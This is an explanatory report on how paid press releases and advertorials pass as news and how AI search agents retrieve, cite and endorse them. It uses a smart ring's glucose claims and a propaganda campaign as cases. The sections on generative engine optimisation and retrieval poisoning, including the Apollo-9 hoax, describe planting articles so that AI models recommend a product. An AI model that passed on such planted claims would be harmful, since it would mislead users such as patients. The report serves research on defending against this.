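# How research agents should weigh paid press releases presented as news

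## Paid press releases and the agents that read them

A research agent is a language model that runs web searches, reads pages and writes an answer with citations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer search modes that do this. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on marketing products to AI systems, cites a survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries in which 39% used AI to discover products or for related tasks. The pages that agents read include press releases, which are statements that organisations issue about themselves for others to publish. A company can pay to place its release on a newspaper's or broadcaster's site, where it looks much like the news around it.

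Suppose a person with diabetes asks an agent whether the HCM Smart Ring can measure blood sugar without a finger prick. A search may return a page on a subdomain of the Mammoth Times, a local newspaper in California. On that page, HealthyCareMaster (2025), the Hong Kong company behind the ring, announces "non-invasive blood glucose monitoring" and cites an average accuracy of 84.7% in a clinical study of 500 people at a Singapore hospital. The company states well below these figures that the ring "is not a medical device". King Newswire's name appears only at the foot of the text, where the firm disclaims any warranty for the content.

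An agent that stopped at the newspaper's site could tell the patient that the ring works. A second search would find *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024), a warning about every brand that the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, published a year before the release. The agency had not authorised any watch or ring that measures or estimates glucose on its own, and it warned that a wrong reading can lead a patient to take too much insulin, which can cause coma or death within hours. In June 2026, Gonzales (2026) reported in *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking* that, despite years of research, still no current Galaxy Watch could measure or estimate glucose on its own.

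### Who writes, who pays and who checks

A company can email a press release to reporters without paying for publication, and the reporters may ignore it or use it as raw material. A reporter at Notebookcheck, a technology site, worked from a release about a smart ring that uses the same glucose technology, and warned readers that the ring would give a range rather than an exact value, so some people should not rely on it. With a paid release, the issuer pays to have it distributed or published, and it can reach readers without going through a reporter.

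Two other kinds of text, advertorials and sponsored content, originate with the publisher. An advertorial is an advertisement in the form of a news article. Sponsored content is an article on a publisher's own pages that an advertiser paid for. Shira Toeplitz Center (2024), in *Beyond Print Toolkit*, a guide for publishers, adds that its makers create it with the client's goals in mind. The two overlap because "advertorial" describes an article's form and "sponsored content" describes the payment arrangement. The trade often calls both "native advertising". When a reader said they did not understand who produces such articles, Kennedy (2024), in *The Portland Press Herald and its owner get enmeshed in a controversy*, replied that it is advertising and that either the advertiser or the paper's advertising department writes it.

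| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who pays | Who checks its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | The organisation it describes, or a PR firm | Nobody pays for publication | The issuer, and a reporter if one takes it up |
| Paid release | The organisation it describes, or a PR firm | The issuer | The issuer; the distributor may disclaim responsibility |
| Advertorial | The advertiser or its agency | The advertiser | The advertiser, sometimes with the publisher's advertising staff |
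| Sponsored content | The advertiser or the publisher's advertising department | The advertiser | The advertiser and the advertising department, seldom the newsroom |
| News agency story | A reporter whom the agency employs | The outlets that buy the agency's stories | The agency's editors |

A disclosure label is the wording or code that tells a reader or a machine that somebody paid for a text. The US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC (2015), explains that labels matter because people who know that something is an advertisement will probably give it different weight or not read it at all. The regulator recommends plain words such as "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement", according to *FTC issues guidance on native advertising*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Some publishers use vaguer labels. Fair Media Council's *Media Decode* (2025) lists "featured partner" and even "original content",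 which an agent could easily take to mean the newspaper's own reporting.

The word "wire" causes a similar confusion because people use it for both distribution services and news agencies. Organisations pay a distribution service, such as PR Newswire, GlobeNewswire or King Newswire, to send their texts to news sites and databases. A news agency, such as AP or Reuters, employs reporters and sells their stories to other outlets. The credits look alike on the page. On the Manila Times site, KOS AI (2025), a Palo Alto company, announced a wearable glucose monitor with "91.3% classification accuracy". The credit "(GLOBE NEWSWIRE)" appears with the place and date at the head of the text, where an agency story would have "(AP)". Near the end, the company notes that its initial results rest on internal testing and that clinical trials are still under way.

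In an AP story, Aleccia (2024) reported the FDA's warning about the same class of device. Medical Xpress, which AP does not own, carried that story much as the Manila Times carried the release. Both are cases of syndication, the publication of one text on several sites by agreement or automatic feed. HealthyCareMaster's release was also syndicated, appearing on the sites of a Nebraska broadcaster and the Californian newspaper. Syndication alone therefore does not show whether a reporter or a company wrote the text. An agent also needs the text's provenance: who wrote it, who paid for it and where it first appeared.

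A page does not always fit into one row of the table. In August 2026 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 ran Muck Rack's *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* (2026) in its news section. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, produced the study itself, and the page's code gives the company's blog as the original address. It is not clear from the page whether any money changed hands, but Muck Rack clearly has an interest in the subject.

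### From question to answer

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, set out a research agent's work as a loop. The user submits a task *t*. At each step the model either issues one or more search queries or stops and returns its final answer, *y*. For each query *q*, the search engine returns a ranked list of results:

P_q = (p₁, …, p_k), where each p_j = (url_j, title_j, snippet_j, text_j)

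The snippet is the short summary under the title on a results page. The text is whatever the software extracted from the page itself, which is sometimes nothing.

For the ring, the first query might be "HCM Smart Ring blood glucose accuracy". A query that contains a little-known product's name already favours the seller, since few other people will have written about it. In the version Wen and colleagues describe, the search engine collects candidates with a fast test such as shared keywords, reorders them with a finer measure of relevance, and passes only the top *k* to the model. A page ranked just below the cut has no influence on that step, so small changes in the question can change the evidence. Wen and colleagues put 30 pairs of questions, each an original and a paraphrase, to seven OpenAI and Gemini models and compared the sites cited. With the Gemini models, the two questions in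 every pair produced different sets of sites.

Many agents then look at titles and snippets and open only the pages that seem useful. The site's owner can influence both, because search engines can take a snippet from a description that the owner writes into the page's code. A snippet from the opening of HealthyCareMaster's release would include the promise of painless monitoring but not the "not a medical device" notice or King Newswire's disclaimer. An agent that opened the page would see both, but opening a page is not always possible. About 30% of the ordinary search results that Chen and colleagues stored for their experiments offered little beyond the snippet, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading.

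The model then combines what it has read, and may search again. Whether it searches for "FDA smart ring glucose" probably matters more for this user than anything in the first list. Finally, it writes the answer and attaches citations to particular claims. A citation normally shows the address where the agent found a text, which may not be where the text was first published. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found citations of syndicated and copied versions of articles. For the ring, the user would see the name of a newspaper.

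### Retrieval, citation and endorsement

This loop could end in several ways. The agent might retrieve the release, find the FDA's warning more relevant, and leave the release out. It might cite the release but say that the manufacturer claims 84.7% accuracy and that the FDA has authorised no such ring. Or it might write that the ring measures blood glucose with 84.7% accuracy. Only the last answer is an endorsement, in which an agent presents a source's claim or recommendation as its own conclusion. Chen and colleagues measure endorsement because a misleading page can appear in the search results without affecting the answer.

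Citation is a poor measure of whether an agent has adopted a source's claims. An agent can cite a release in order to reject it, and can absorb a company's claim without citing the company. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports a count by GetCited, which sells article placements. The 86% figure measures exposure to commercial pages, not how many of the answers adopted those pages' claims.

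To measure endorsement, Chen and colleagues use a second language model to score each answer in two ways. The first score is binary and records whether the agent recommended the product that the planted pages promote. The second runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the answer has shifted from a reference answer towards the promoter's goal. The second score catches cases that the first would miss. For example, an agent might decline to recommend the ring but still describe it as a clinically validated device, which is most of what the seller wanted.

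An agent can also make the opposite error, false rejection, which means dismissing a true claim or a genuine product because it distrusts the sources. Small companies often announce real products through paid releases, and for some of those products a release may be the only detailed description online. An agent that refused to believe any paid release would not be fooled by HealthyCareMaster's marketing, but it would also be useless for many ordinary questions.

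### Optimised pages and planted ones

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing or placing web content so that AI answers will mention it. It is the successor to search engine optimisation, which aims for a high place in a list of links. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GEO its first formal treatment in 2024. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) recounts their finding that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an answer. HealthyCareMaster's release includes a hospital's name and six performance statistics, though its writer may or may not have had AI in mind. Such features help only if the page gets into the model's context, a step that *SAGEO Arena* (2026) faults earlier experiments for skipping. Wen and colleagues describe how commercial practitioners, who can't skip that step, write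 some passages to match the many ways a user might phrase a question and others to raise the product's standing once the model reads them. The practitioners then spread both kinds across the client's own site and outside sites. Retrieval poisoning means planting false or slanted content where an agent's searches will find it. Wen and colleagues say that honest and dishonest optimisers have the same objective, visibility. Honest optimisers accept the constraint that their content must be true and open to checking.

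For a Chinese television investigation in March 2026, reporters invented a wristband, the "Apollo-9", that supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and a noninvasive blood glucose monitor. According to China Daily, two mainstream AI models began recommending it within hours after more than a dozen promotional articles were uploaded to a GEO platform. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that the articles came with reviews by fictional consumers and praise from nonexistent experts, and that several AI platforms were recommending the wristband three days later. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) attributes such cases to poisoned training data. The speed suggests retrieval instead, because developers do not normally retrain a chatbot within hours after an article appears, but a search can find the article that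 quickly.

The smart ring is a harder case, because the study in the release is real. *Assessing Elevated Blood Glucose Levels Through Blood Glucose Evaluation and Monitoring* (Shi, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023) reports the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that HealthyCareMaster quotes. But the researchers tested a wristband, the Actxa Spark+ Series 2, not the ring, and Actxa staff were among the authors. Their software sorted readings into normal and elevated, with the line at 7.8 mmol/L, rather than estimating a glucose value. It used the wearer's age, body mass index and family history of diabetes along with the sensor data. Eight of the 500 participants had diabetes. The researchers wrote that the model still needed validation on an independent sample.

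Even a correct percentage can mislead. HealthyCareMaster quotes a precision of 87.51%, which means that about seven in eight of the software's "elevated" verdicts were right. Together with the reported sensitivity of 81.05% and specificity of 88.3%, this implies that roughly half of the test readings really were elevated, as one might expect when most participants have just had a sugary drink before their second measurement. If only 100 of 1,000 readings were elevated, the software would, at the same sensitivity and specificity, flag 81 of those and about 105 of the 900 normal ones, so fewer than half of its "elevated" verdicts would be right.

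In fairness to the company, Shi and colleagues describe their method as suitable for other wearables, and the sensor may work as well in a ring as in a wristband. Researchers have since collected data from 885 people, 473 of them with diabetes, for a larger study of the technology. *Assessment of Blood Glucose Measurement Using New Noninvasive Technology* describes the protocol but gives no accuracy results. The numbers in the release are true, but the reader will probably draw a conclusion that they do not support.

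An agent should be able to expose the Apollo-9 hoax by looking for the product outside its own publicity, in a shop or a regulator's register. If it looks up HealthyCareMaster's figures, however, it will find a journal article that confirms all of them, and a careless agent could then trust the release more than before. To avoid this, it would have to ask which device the researchers tested, on whom, and for what. Filters against false content offer little help because, as Wen and colleagues point out, commercial promotion often works through accurate text that breaks no rule.

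So an agent can't accept a paid release just because its facts check out, or discard it just because a company paid for it. How much should the release change the agent's answer, and how can anyone tell from the agent's answers whether they changed by the right amount?

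## How paid text reaches news pages and loses its label

An agent can give a paid release the right weight only if it recognises it as one. The difficulty of recognising it depends largely on how the text reached the page. A feed can publish a release word for word with the distributor's name still attached. An advertorial's disclaimer may appear only in the last few lines. A journalist who rewrites a release may leave no sign of it.

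### Automatic feeds

Some newspapers' sites include a page of share prices and business headlines that an outside company fills automatically. The page carries the newspaper's name and uses part of its web address. In *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services*, Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023) at Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, describe how a propaganda campaign used such pages. The campaign, which they call HaiEnergy, promoted the political interests of the Chinese government. It already had at least 72 fake news sites on infrastructure linked to a Chinese PR firm, Shanghai Haixun Technology.

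Campaign articles appeared on Times Newswire and World Newswire, which describe themselves as press release services, and on subdomains of real US news outlets. A subdomain is a section of a site with its own prefix, such as "markets" or "business", in front of the usual address. The site's owner can point it at another company's computers. Mandiant identified at least 32 subdomains that had pointed to infrastructure of FinancialContent, a US company that supplies stock data and financial news. The outlets included the Arizona Republic, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, the Buffalo News and many small-town papers, among them the Mammoth Times, whose site later carried HealthyCareMaster's release about its ring.

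Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had hacked the outlets, and no technical link between Haixun and either the release services or FinancialContent. It thinks the outlets may have taken a feed of financial data that came with the articles. Something similar happened in 2013, when Boston.com, the sister site of the Boston Globe, carried a false story that the New York Times columnist Paul Krugman had filed for bankruptcy. Nobody at Boston.com or the Globe had reviewed the story. According to a former editor, Boston.com had partnered with FinancialContent for "stock data", and the news stories were "additional content provided on the side".

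A reader of one of the 32 subdomains would see the newspaper's name in the address and a layout that imitated its main site. The articles that Mandiant shows credit Times Newswire as their source, and a line at the bottom of the page credits the "Data & News" to CloudQuote, a FinancialContent service. Most people probably wouldn't recognize either name. An agent that knew what Times Newswire was could conclude that it had found a press release, but the credits show only how the text was distributed and don't identify who was behind it. Mandiant connected the articles to HaiEnergy by matching them with text on the campaign's known fake sites and by tracking the social media accounts that promoted them.

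Even when a news page credits the newswire, that credit can disappear when another site cites the page. Mandiant found that an article on one of the fake news sites attributed its information to the Arizona Republic's subdomain, which still credited Times Newswire. Someone who read only the fake site would see a real newspaper cited as the source. This is press-release laundering, in which a release passes through other sites until readers can no longer see who wrote or paid for it.

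The campaign may also have paid for events to write about. Two small protests took place in Washington in 2022, and Mandiant obtained information that an unnamed client had commissioned both. Times Newswire published articles about them, which the subdomains repeated word for word. Mandiant found no mention of either protest outside the campaign and the paid promoters around it. An agent checking the story would find video of real people holding placards, so the absence of any reporter's account would be a better clue than the footage.

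Mandiant judged that campaigns of this kind had largely failed to attract real readers. A research agent could still find their pages, because a search engine can return a page that hardly anyone has visited.

Ordinary companies use similar feeds, usually with their own names on the text. In May 2026 Copyleaks (2026), which sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced its part in a study of AI writing on the web. On a subdomain of the American Press site, the line "GlobeNewswire | Copyleaks" appears under the headline. A site about film and television auditions has the same announcement without that line, and the only sign of its origin at the top is "(GLOBE NEWSWIRE)" after the place and date.

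Text on a news agency's site isn't always reporting, either. The Australian agency AAP publishes press releases on its site, including one in which PR Newswire promotes its own AI product. A note that this service "aggregates press releases and media statements from around the world" appears only after the text ends. An agent that trusted everything on AAP's site would mistake PR Newswire's marketing for agency news.

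### Advertorials behind advertisements

Many news sites show a panel of recommended articles below or beside their stories. Some of these are ads, which can lead to a page on another site that looks like an article, with an author, readers' comments and a product to buy. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale count of such pages. It includes only "problematic" advertorials, which look like articles and show signs of deception, such as invented testimonials, hard-to-find disclaimers or a suspicious domain.

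The researchers chose 450 news sites from traffic rankings for 59 countries. Between October 2024 and February 2025, their software visited the sites five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the US. On each visit it opened the home page and five random inner pages. It collected 186,124 distinct ad addresses, which led to more than 11,000 landing pages.

Each landing page then went through two tests. The first checked for parts of a typical advertorial, such as the code that produces customer reviews or imitation Facebook comments, and for any of 103 disclaimer phrases in seven languages. The second used a classifier to estimate whether the domain was malicious, based on 24 features, mostly from security and reputation services such as VirusTotal and ScamAdviser. A page counted as a problematic advertorial only if both tests flagged it.

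The software found over 10,000 ads on 193 of the news sites, leading to 302 advertorial domains. These totals are almost certainly too low. When the researchers checked 731 landing pages by hand, they found that the software had wrongly flagged no pages but had caught only about 60% of the 229 advertorials.

The paper's headline figure is that one in three news websites serve ads for these pages. The researchers calculated this share separately for each location, out of the sites their software visited from there, rather than by dividing the 193 by 450, which would give 43%.

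| Visitor's location | News sites visited | Sites with such ads | Share | Advertorial domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First EU country | 435 | 151 | 34.7% | 93 |
| Second EU country | 437 | 160 | 36.6% | 88 |
| United States | 429 | 157 | 36.6% | 223 |

The 193 appears to be the number of sites that served such an ad in at least one location. So about 35% is the better figure for what one visitor might encounter, and 43% is better for the share of the sites that carry these ads at all. Neither figure applies to news sites in general, because the researchers picked sites for geographical spread and changes in popularity, not at random.

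About 44% of the advertorials promoted health products, compared with 6% of the ordinary ads. Many disclosed that they were advertisements. The sentence "This website is an advertisement and not a news publication" appeared on 43% of the advertorial domains when viewed from the US. Short banners such as "Advertorial" were usually at the very top of the page, but the median full disclaimer was 96% of the way down, where few people would read it. In 42% of disclaimers, the contrast between text and background fell below the minimum in web accessibility guidelines, and 69% of disclaimers and banners were in smaller type than the page's median. The disclaimers were also about three school grades harder to read than the rest of the article. The share of advertorials with disclaimers may be slightly overstated, because the software searched for disclaimer phrases and was probably more likely to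 catch a page that had one.

Pale grey type becomes ordinary text when software extracts it, so an agent that receives the whole page might notice a disclaimer that most people would miss. A tool that passes on only the first part of a long page would cut the disclaimer off. Checking the domain's home page might not help, because some home pages were blank and others belonged to an apparently unrelated business, such as an architectural firm, while the advertorials sat on inner pages. The researchers did not test agents, so the net effect is unclear.

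The study covers outside pages that readers reach through ads on news sites. It does not cover sponsored content on the outlets' own pages, and the researchers did not assess how clearly the news sites labelled the ads. Agents mostly reach pages through search, and an agent that found an advertorial that way would not see the "Sponsored" label an ad network had put beside the link. But more than half of the domains whose registration records the researchers obtained were less than two years old, and such new sites may not rank well enough for agents to find them often.

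### Releases that journalists rewrite

A journalist can turn a press release into a news story without the issuer paying the newspaper. The story then requires no advertising label, but readers still don't see who supplied the facts.

In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), Lewis, Williams and Franklin of Cardiff University measured how often this happened in Britain. They examined two weeks of domestic news from spring 2006: 2,207 items from the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from television and radio. For each item, they searched for press releases, agency stories and other coverage that the journalist might have used.

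They traced 19% of the newspaper stories and 17% of the broadcast stories wholly or mainly to PR material. Counting every story with confirmed PR content raises the shares to 41% and 52%. These figures are minimums because publicists also work through private conversations that leave no documents to find. Health had the highest share of stories wholly or mainly from PR, at 37%. One Daily Mail article about a hay fever vaccine reproduced the drug company's press release without adding anything.

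The newspapers also rarely credited news agencies. 49% of their stories came wholly or mainly from agency copy or other media, but only 1% carried an agency's credit, while 72% carried a journalist's name. The agencies also passed on press releases. Of 259 stories that seemed to rest entirely on PR material, 47% closely followed agency copy. A company's release could therefore pass through an agency and appear in a newspaper under a reporter's name.

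Some journalists added a good deal to the releases they used. To publicise its mortgages, the finance company Easymoney commissioned research on young people's impatience, and newspapers repeated the release fairly uncritically. BBC radio's Today programme based a debate on the same release, in which a psychologist criticised both the findings and the use of hasty research for publicity. The fact that a story came from a release is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it.

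The Cardiff figures are now twenty years old, and the newer studies are narrower. In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations for journalists using the models at work. They identified two outlets, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean country, and matched the conversations to 111 published articles. The journalists had pasted in 182 pieces of source material, including 34 press releases. In the median case, about 62% of the model's draft reappeared in the same order in the published article. The study shows that a press release can become news with a model doing most of the rewriting, but two outlets are too few to show how common this is.

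The PR trade site Everything-PR examined 52 articles covering ten announcements and found original reporting in two of them (*Media Originality Study*, 2026). The site describes the study as a pilot and does not present the result as an industry rate. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a much larger collection, in which 28,735 of 32,789 covered releases (88%) had appeared in exactly one outlet. Many of these cases were automatic republication. HealthyCareMaster's release appeared on at least two news sites, which would have been unusual in that collection.

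*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) classified 150 pairs of near-identical articles and found that 52 pairs carried the same agency story, while only 8 reproduced a press release or statement. But the software used could not recognise reworded copies, which are common. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 articles by the Slovenian Press Agency with the foreign agency stories that the agency receives, and reports reuse in 52% of the articles. Its table of matches supports a lower figure, 387 articles or 37%, after excluding cases where the Slovenian article came first. One sentence corresponded to just one other in only 4.4% of cases, because the journalists had mostly merged, split or paraphrased the originals. If journalists treat releases the same way, a search for a release's exact words will miss much of its influence.

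### Releases that AI writes

Companies now often use AI to write press releases. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran it on 178,672 English-language releases from PR Newswire. Pangram's *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 34% of them contained AI text. The share rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026.

The headline overstates the data. The software classified 15,205 of the 61,523 releases it flagged as entirely AI-written, which is about 8.5% of the whole collection, and the rest as a mix of human and AI text. One issuer, HelloNation, accounts for 2,198 of the fully AI-written releases, or about one in seven. It produces marketing for local businesses in the style of editorial articles, so its press releases are close to advertorials in form.

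Pangram has a commercial interest in the finding, since worry about AI text helps sell detectors. But its technology also has users without that interest. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used a tool called Open Pangram on almost half a million web pages. This suggests the researchers trusted the detector, but it didn't test the detector's accuracy on press releases.

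*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), an academic paper, gives a different estimate for the earlier years. It uses word frequencies across a whole collection of up to 537,413 releases from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Newswire, dated from January 2022 to September 2024. According to Gizmodo's *AI Finds Its Niche Writing Corporate Press Releases*, the AI-written share peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and then stayed roughly level. Pangram rescanned the PR Newswire part of that collection, and Aerts argues that the academic method overestimates the share.

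Surveys support the upward trend. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) is based on nearly 1,000 respondents. The share rose to 70% of 1,016 respondents the next year, according to Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026). Both figures include anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't show how many releases are written with it.

None of this shows that AI-written releases are less accurate than others, but AI certainly makes them cheaper to produce. A company could issue several differently worded versions of one announcement, which would be harder for software to link than exact copies. Pangram did not measure whether companies do this.

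### What disclosure rules require

The EU, the US and the UK all expect advertisers to make paid articles recognisable, according to Papadogiannakis and colleagues. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from promoting a product through editorial content they have paid for unless they make the payment clear in the content or "by images or sounds clearly identifiable by the consumer".

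In the US, the FTC prohibits deceptive advertising. Its guidance is to place a disclosure "as close as possible to where users will look first", in type and colours that are easy to read. The FTC also says the disclosure should remain when others republish the ad or when it appears in unpaid search results. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority asks for a label "upfront, in a prominent and easily noticeable place", and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 includes a ban similar to the EU's. Papadogiannakis and colleagues conclude that advertorials with disclaimers at the bottom meet neither US nor European standards.

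These rules fit advertorials better than press releases. The issuer of a release may have paid only the distributor, and the newspaper may receive the text through a feed it subscribed to for share prices, so it is less clear who must label what. Consumer law would also barely apply to HaiEnergy's articles, which promoted a government's politics rather than a product.

Agents face a further difficulty because the rules protect people who look at a page. A clear label inside a picture could satisfy the EU directive and still be missing from the text an agent receives.

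### Labels in a page's code

Publishers can also mark paid text in a page's code. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines, includes a type called AdvertiserContentArticle for articles that an outside party has paid to place or to have produced to its specifications. Software could use that type to identify paid articles without having to interpret labels such as "featured partner."

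Google introduced a different marker in 2019, the link attribute rel="sponsored". Publishers add it to paid links so that the search engine does not count them as free recommendations. The attribute is only a hint that the text itself was bought, because a reporter's honest product review can also contain sponsored links if the publisher earns a commission on sales.

A third item of code, the canonical tag, can reveal where a text came from, although it is not a disclosure label. It gives the address that search engines should treat as the main version of a page. When a news site republishes a company's article, the tag may give the address of the company's original, as it did on KIRO 7's copy of Muck Rack's study.

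| Sign of origin or payment | Where it sits | What it indicates | How an agent can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner such as "Sponsored" | Near the headline | Somebody paid for the article | Software discards it along with the menus |
| Label inside a picture | In the page's layout | Somebody paid for the article | Software extracts only text |
| Credit such as "(GLOBE NEWSWIRE)" | Start of the text | The text is a release | An editor deletes it, or the agent takes it for a news agency's credit |
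| Written disclaimer | Often the end of the text | Who paid, or who accepts no responsibility | A tool passes on only the beginning |
| AdvertiserContentArticle | The page's code | An outside party paid for the article | The publisher never added it, or the tool drops the code |
| rel="sponsored" | The code of a link | Somebody paid for the link | The tool keeps the link's words but not its attributes |
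| Canonical tag | The page's code | Where the main version is | The republishing site inserts its own address |

The disclosure rules described above do not require any of the labels in code, and a publisher that does not want to draw attention to a paid article has little reason to add one. An agent can therefore treat AdvertiserContentArticle as good evidence of payment when present, but its absence is very weak evidence that an article was unpaid.

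### Where the label drops out

Republication is the best-documented way that text loses its label, though the evidence concerns source credits more than advertising labels. In the Cardiff study, news agency copy supplied about half of the newspaper stories, but only 1% named an agency. Mandiant documented a similar loss for a press release, when the article that republished it cited the Arizona Republic's subdomain instead of Times Newswire. There seems to be no count of how many paid releases lose their distributor's name when other sites republish them.

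Ordinary editing could remove the label from a paid release. Metales and colleagues imitated the way client newspapers edit agency copy by removing the place, date and agency credit from 200 articles, along with the first line and the last 30% of each. The same edits to HealthyCareMaster's release would have removed King Newswire's disclaimer, which was at the foot of the text, even if the editor had not meant to hide it.

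Republished articles can also lose the canonical tag that points to the original. Pangram's *How journalists feel about citing AI-generated PR, according to data* (2026) appeared under "News" on the site of a radio station in Dayton, Ohio, and also ran on the site of KKYX, another radio station. Both copies have canonical tags that give an address on Pangram's blog, as does the Media Copilot's copy of Pangram's *In June, nearly 50% of press releases were written with AI* (2026). But when the Californian television station KESQ ran that second article, the page's code gave KESQ's own address as canonical and listed Stacker, a company that distributes stories to news sites, as the author. An agent that relied on these fields would trace three of the four pages to Pangram and miss the fourth, though four pages are too few to show how often this happens.

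Text extraction can also remove the label. Before a model reads a page, software usually strips out menus, ads, pictures and code, and keeps the text it identifies as the article. A disclosure label resembles the material this software is built to remove, because it is short, stands apart from the paragraphs, and uses the same words on many pages. Metales and colleagues improved their copy detector by deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles. An agent's reading tool that cleaned pages this way would also delete a distributor's standard disclaimer.

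In the text extracted from The Media Copilot's copy of Aerts's article, an advertisement for newsroom data services appears between the findings about cheap distribution services and the chart that illustrates them. The advertisement opens with the word "Sponsored", and nothing marks where it ends. Without that word, a model might well read the advertisement as part of Pangram's study. Given how extraction works, it could plausibly drop such a label, but measuring this would require comparing labelled pages with the text that agents' tools actually deliver.

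Search snippets leave even less room for a label. When an agent cannot open the page, a disclosure reaches the model only if it is in the title or the snippet. A snippet taken from the description in the code of KESQ's page would consist of the article's opening sentences and break off at the words "Pangram looked". It would name the company in the third person, as if a reporter at the station were describing somebody else's research. Nobody appears to have counted how often snippets hide a text's origin in this way.

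## How often AI answers cite paid or disguised sources

Two companies that sell software to the public relations trade have each counted millions of links in AI answers, and in most of their counts press releases make up about 1% of the links or less. Two audits of election questions in autumn 2026 found that ChatGPT cited political sites disguised as local news in at least half of its answers. These results can both be right, because the link counts average over questions on many subjects, from soundbars to cinnamon rolls, while the auditors asked about races that the disguised sites covered heavily.

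### What the link counts include

Muck Rack has run the longest series of these studies. In July 2025, Muck Rack (2025) put hundreds of thousands of queries to two versions each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including GPT-4o. The next edition, *What is AI Reading?* (2025), covers more than a million links and adds Perplexity, an AI search engine. Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026) announces the May 2026 edition, which covers more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what's fueling AI search today* gives that edition's 1.1% figure for press releases.

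BuzzStream, whose customers pitch stories to journalists and websites, counted 4 million citations in AI answers in the week starting January 27, 2026. Its report, *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations*, covers 3,600 prompts about ten industries, given to ChatGPT, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
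| Muck Rack | July 2025 | Releases on any site | 1.2% |
| Muck Rack | December 2025 | Releases on any site | About 6% |
| Muck Rack | December 2025 | Links to three large distribution services | 1% |
| Muck Rack, via PR Daily | May 2026 | Releases | 1.1% |
| Muck Rack | May 2026 | Paid and advertorial content | 0.3% |
| BuzzStream | January–February 2026 | Links to distribution services | 0.21% |
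| BuzzStream | January–February 2026 | Releases on syndication sites such as Yahoo and MSN | 0.04% |
| BuzzStream | January–February 2026 | Releases and news on companies' own sites | 2.98% |

Muck Rack's figure rose fivefold in five months and then fell almost as quickly. McCormick (2026), in *What is AI actually reading*, quotes the company as attributing the fall mostly to ChatGPT citing press releases less often. The May edition also left out Perplexity, so it isn't fully comparable with earlier editions. A change that OpenAI makes to one product can change the average severalfold, so 1.1% is an estimate for the spring of 2026 rather than a stable rate across AI systems.

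Moraru (2026), in *Earned Media and AI Citations*, describes Muck Rack's October edition, which covers 207 million citations in more than 40 million answers. Journalism fell from about 27% of citations in May to 22% in September. Moraru also warns against a popular reading of Muck Rack's headline figure, that "earned" media supplies 84% of citations. That category includes Wikipedia, government pages and academic papers, few of which involve a publicist.

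The headline finding of Muck Rack's December report was that press releases had grown from 0.2% to 1% of citations, but those figures count only links to PR Newswire, Business Wire and GlobeNewswire. Releases on all sites made up about 6%. That figure is more useful to anyone building an agent, because an agent that recognised releases by those three addresses would have missed about five out of six. The proportion was the same in July.

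BuzzStream's results depend even more on which sources are counted. Distribution services and syndicated releases together make up 0.25% of its citations. Adding companies' own newsrooms brings the total to about 3.2%, and on ChatGPT newsroom pages alone made up 18.15%. When BuzzStream asked ChatGPT what products or services Target offers, ChatGPT cited a 2015 release on Target's corporate site about a completed deal with CVS Health. The release is an odd source for that question, but its web address shows that the text is Target's, which is harder to tell when a release appears on a newspaper's subdomain.

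### What sorting by type can miss

Both companies had to decide whether each page was a press release, and they could have misclassified releases that pass for articles. To spot releases, BuzzStream looked for authors whose names didn't match the publication and checked those cases by hand. Its researcher says in *How to Get Cited By AI Using Digital PR* that he also used canonical tags to spot syndicated copies. That check could miss KESQ's copy of Pangram's article, because the canonical tag contains the station's own address. BuzzStream concedes that some sites repost releases without labelling them.

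Muck Rack's December report defines a press release as one "published on any site", which is the right definition for this purpose, but it doesn't explain how the company identified them. Software that sorted pages by address would count two of Muck Rack's own announcements as journalism. The July 2025 announcement appeared on the same Mammoth Times subdomain that later carried HealthyCareMaster's ring, and the May 2026 one on a subdomain of a local news site in Folsom.

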